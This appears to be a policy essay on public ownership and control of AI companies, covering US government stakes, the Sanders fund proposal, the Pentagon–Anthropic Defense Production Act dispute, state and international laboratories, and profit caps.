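So far the US government has bought shares instead. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel in return for $8.9 billion from grants it had already awarded to the company. Days before the agreement, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China.

The deal gave the government little formal control. The government took no seat on the board and, under the terms Intel announced, agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business. The stake has risen greatly in value. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued it at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, after a peak of $61 billion.

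By then Intel was one of many such companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* took its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Tad DeHaven, an analyst there, said the administration had built this portfolio without congressional approval. He compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, because it regulates companies, buys from them and now owns parts of them.

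OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares, according to a July report, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Reuters that month that the company had held no such talks. Trump had been enthusiastic about public stakes in June, and *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) quotes him saying that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". When *TIME* later asked him about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism for the plan existed.

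A small government stake in OpenAI would give officials almost no control over the company but a large financial reason not to slow it down. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion. If regulators delayed a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose $7 billion on paper, far more than it has earned in any quarter from its share of Nvidia's sales to China.

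An AI company might welcome a limited public claim on its profits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that AI firms face a crisis of legitimacy and could gain political cover by offering one. He counts this in favour of such stakes, but the arrangement would also suit a company that wants the state to treat its success as a national interest. A government can take that view even without a stake. The War Department was concerned about du Pont's future without owning any of its shares.

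Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. His planned bill would put half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other large AI companies into a public fund. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board. Sanders argued that the companies had built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it produces should benefit everyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, he modeled the proposal on the funds in which Norway and Alaska save their oil revenue.

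Half the seats on a company's board could be enough to block a dangerous project. Sanders, who has also called for a halt to building AI data centres, might well want directors who would do that. But whoever controlled the government would probably choose the directors, and those chosen by Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI wins", could press a cautious company to go faster.

The fund would also give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. It would at first pay dividends to all Americans and later help finance healthcare, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Half of OpenAI would be worth $700 billion at the valuation the company sought. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of that each year, roughly 340 million Americans would receive about $82 each. That is too little to change many votes, but stakes in several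 fast-growing companies could eventually pay much more. Politicians would then find it harder to support a pause that reduced everyone's dividend.

A golden share would avoid much of this problem. The US government has one in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the training or release of a particular model without giving it a claim on the profits. The share would restrain the company only if the government were willing to use the veto, but the government would not lose money by using it.

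### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government can also direct a company it does not own. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other business, decide how it allocates goods and services, and require it to accept contracts. Officials used the law during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents still use its milder powers, such as financial support for production.

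In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the first AI developer to put its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's contract forbade using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which conflicted with those limits.

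Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that the company had until 5.01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, officials would invoke the Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede", according to Mint's *Can Anthopic be blacklisted by Trump admin?*.

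Whether the Act reached that far depended on what the Pentagon meant to demand. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two possible orders:

- **Dropping the contractual limits.** The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its limits were part of the service, and that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.
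- **Retraining the model.** An order to train the restrictions out of Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. The Act does not clearly authorise that, and such an order might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

A law specialist told AP for *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no president had ever used the Act to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein also noticed that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic a danger to its supply chain while claiming that the company's product was essential to national defence.

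The courts never had to decide what the Act allowed. On the Friday of the deadline, according to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and chose instead to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It formally did so in March, under two laws. The label allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon had previously suggested that Anthropic would lose future business as a result.

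Anthropic challenged both decisions, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but reasoned that because it built restrictions into its models, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would one day block a military task.

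The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning would apply to almost any developer that supplies and maintains its own model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expected the court to agree in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

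Interwar reformers accused private firms of dragging governments towards war. In this dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on military technology, and Anthropic, a private firm, wanted to keep them. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and could go to court, advantages that a state laboratory would not have.

But its refusal probably did little to slow military AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reported that the Pentagon was already negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI over uses that included drone swarms and cyberattacks. Anthropic's defenders did not want a slower contest with China either. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that misusing the Act would weaken America in that competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In October, former CIA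 director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that the company's position strengthened America's lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

### Would a state laboratory slow down?

Full nationalisation would remove some pressures that a 5 per cent stake would leave in place. The managers of a state laboratory would not hold shares that rose in value with warnings about China, and a federal agency cannot fund a super PAC. If the government merged all the leading developers, it would also end the competition among them, so the single laboratory could delay training for six weeks, as Anthropic did, or for six months, without losing customers to a domestic rival.

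The best argument for nationalisation depends on the government wanting to slow down. Trump refused to do so in September 2026, even though two leading developers had asked for a slowdown. France nationalised many of its arms factories in 1936, but it began a large rearmament programme the same year because it feared Germany, and state ownership neither caused nor reduced that fear.

Publicly owned laboratories can also push for escalation. In 1978, when President Carter was seeking a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, two government-owned weapons laboratories run by the University of California, met him to argue against it. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later claimed that they had changed the president's mind. He may have exaggerated their influence, as William Shearer may have done with his own at the 1927 naval conference, and the treaty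 had other powerful opponents. But Agnew had a motive to oppose the ban even without shareholders, because his laboratory's work depended on testing.

The Manhattan Project is a poor model for restraint. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project had acquired other purposes by then. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of that evidence.

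A state that owns an AI laboratory also loses the laboratory's leaders as independent critics. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a slower pace, they contradicted the president in public and kept their jobs. The head of a government laboratory who did the same would be a subordinate opposing official policy. The California ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon, but the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the Constitution does not give public employees such protection for what they say as part of their duties. Academics and members of Congress could still object, but they would know less about what the laboratory was building than its leaders do.

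In 1936 most of the senators on the Nye Committee wanted the government to own arms factories, but a minority opposed the idea. The minority worried that the people who depended on a government factory would press for orders to keep it running in peacetime. A state-owned data centre would be even more expensive to leave idle, because its chips become obsolete quickly. If the government spent $50 billion on chips that lost their value over five years, each idle day would waste about $27 million.

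The problem is less serious for data centres than it was for arms factories, for two reasons. A data centre employs far fewer people than a shipyard once it is running, so fewer local voters depend on it. It can also do other work. A powder factory is nearly useless without military orders, but a government could lend a data centre's chips to medical researchers or weather forecasters while it paused the training of a dangerous model. Legislators could require such lending in advance, so that managers never had to choose between a risky training run and an idle data centre.

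Even the Nye Committee's majority would have left aircraft production to private firms, at a time when designs were changing fast. AI models change even faster, and a government laboratory that needed a new appropriation for each generation would soon fall behind. It could also lose its best researchers, who could found new companies or move abroad unless the government restricted them too.

A slow public laboratory might help restrain AI development, but a government that feared China would be unlikely to accept second place for long. It would probably buy the best private models as well, just as the US government bought arms from both its own arsenals and private firms between the wars. To slow development overall, the government would have to limit private developers as well as run its own laboratory, and a law limiting private developers might make public ownership unnecessary.

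### One laboratory for several countries

An international laboratory could in theory end the race between states as well as companies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, fund the laboratory jointly and share the benefits. Members would not need to hurry, because nobody could overtake them.

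The ban would provide most of the restraint, but it is also the hardest part to obtain. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, whose cash-and-carry plan Congress had adopted in 1937, presented an American proposal for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, while America wanted working controls first, and the plan failed. The United States and China would face the same argument over which of them had to close its laboratories first.

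*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, suggested an easier start. Intelsat was a satellite network that the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded in 1964, with votes weighted by investment. The United States was willing to accept partners because it kept the largest share, and they accepted its leadership in return for satellite service and a say in decisions. A similar arrangement for AI could let other countries restrain an American project as members of it.

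But the Soviet Union never joined the original arrangement and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could exist side by side without much danger. If China responded to an American-led AI laboratory in the same way, two well-funded public laboratories would be racing each other, each backed by more governments than before.

### Capping the prize

A profit limit leaves a company private but reduces what its owners can earn. In the 1930s the Vinson-Trammell Act limited profits on American naval ships and aircraft to a percentage of the contract price. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns voluntarily. In 2019 the organisation, until then purely a non-profit, created a company to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

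OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025 and issued ordinary shares. The non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent and kept the power to appoint the company's board. Altman had told employees that May that the cap made sense when a single effort seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong companies. Investors had also pressed for the change. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round that spring, could have reduced its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

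The original cap was too high to have done much anyway. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into a developer with a 10 per cent chance of winning the race. Their shares would be worth $2 trillion if it won and nothing otherwise. The company could raise its chance to 15 per cent by cutting safety work and buying more chips, which would cost the investors another $8 billion.

| Cap on returns | Most the investors can receive | Expected profit at normal speed | Change in expected profit from going faster |
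|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 trillion | $190 billion | +$92 billion |
| 100 times | $1 trillion | $90 billion | +$42 billion |
| 20 times | $200 billion | $10 billion | +$2 billion |
| 12 times | $120 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 5 times | $50 billion | −$5 billion | −$5.5 billion |

With a cap of 100 times, going even faster adds $42 billion to the investors' expected profit. With a cap of 5 times, nobody would have invested. Only a cap between 10 and 16 times would keep the company in business and make the extra speed a bad investment. A regulator setting such a cap would have to estimate the odds of winning and the size of the prize, and nobody knows either.

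Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a softer limit in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Each company can make the promise early at little expected cost, because it knows it will probably never earn so much. For the same reason, the promise has little effect on what the company does today.

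The clause is mainly a way to share wealth, and so are the taxes and public funds that others have suggested. In 2021 Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, to give every American adult a stake. In 2025 Amodei floated a tax of about 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue. OpenAI has since proposed a Public Wealth Fund.

None of these would do much to make racing less attractive. If the public owned half of the uncapped company in the example, as under the Sanders plan, private investors would bear half the cost of going faster and receive half the gain. Speeding up would still earn them $46 billion. The public would earn the same amount, so a fund that wanted the highest return would also vote for speed. A cap, by contrast, takes all returns above a certain point, so investors gain nothing from a prize bigger than that.

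A profit cap also would not affect a founder who wants to be first or who believes a rival would use the technology badly. Lower returns might even give such people more influence within a company, because investors who cared only about money would go elsewhere.

Investors could easily go elsewhere if only one company capped their returns. Congress could prevent this within the United States by imposing the same limit on every American developer, although it suspended the Vinson-Trammell profit limits in 1940, when it wanted ships and aircraft quickly. Congress could not cap the returns of DeepSeek's investors, but that may matter less than it seems while American chip controls last, since DeepSeek has complained of a shortage of chips, not money.
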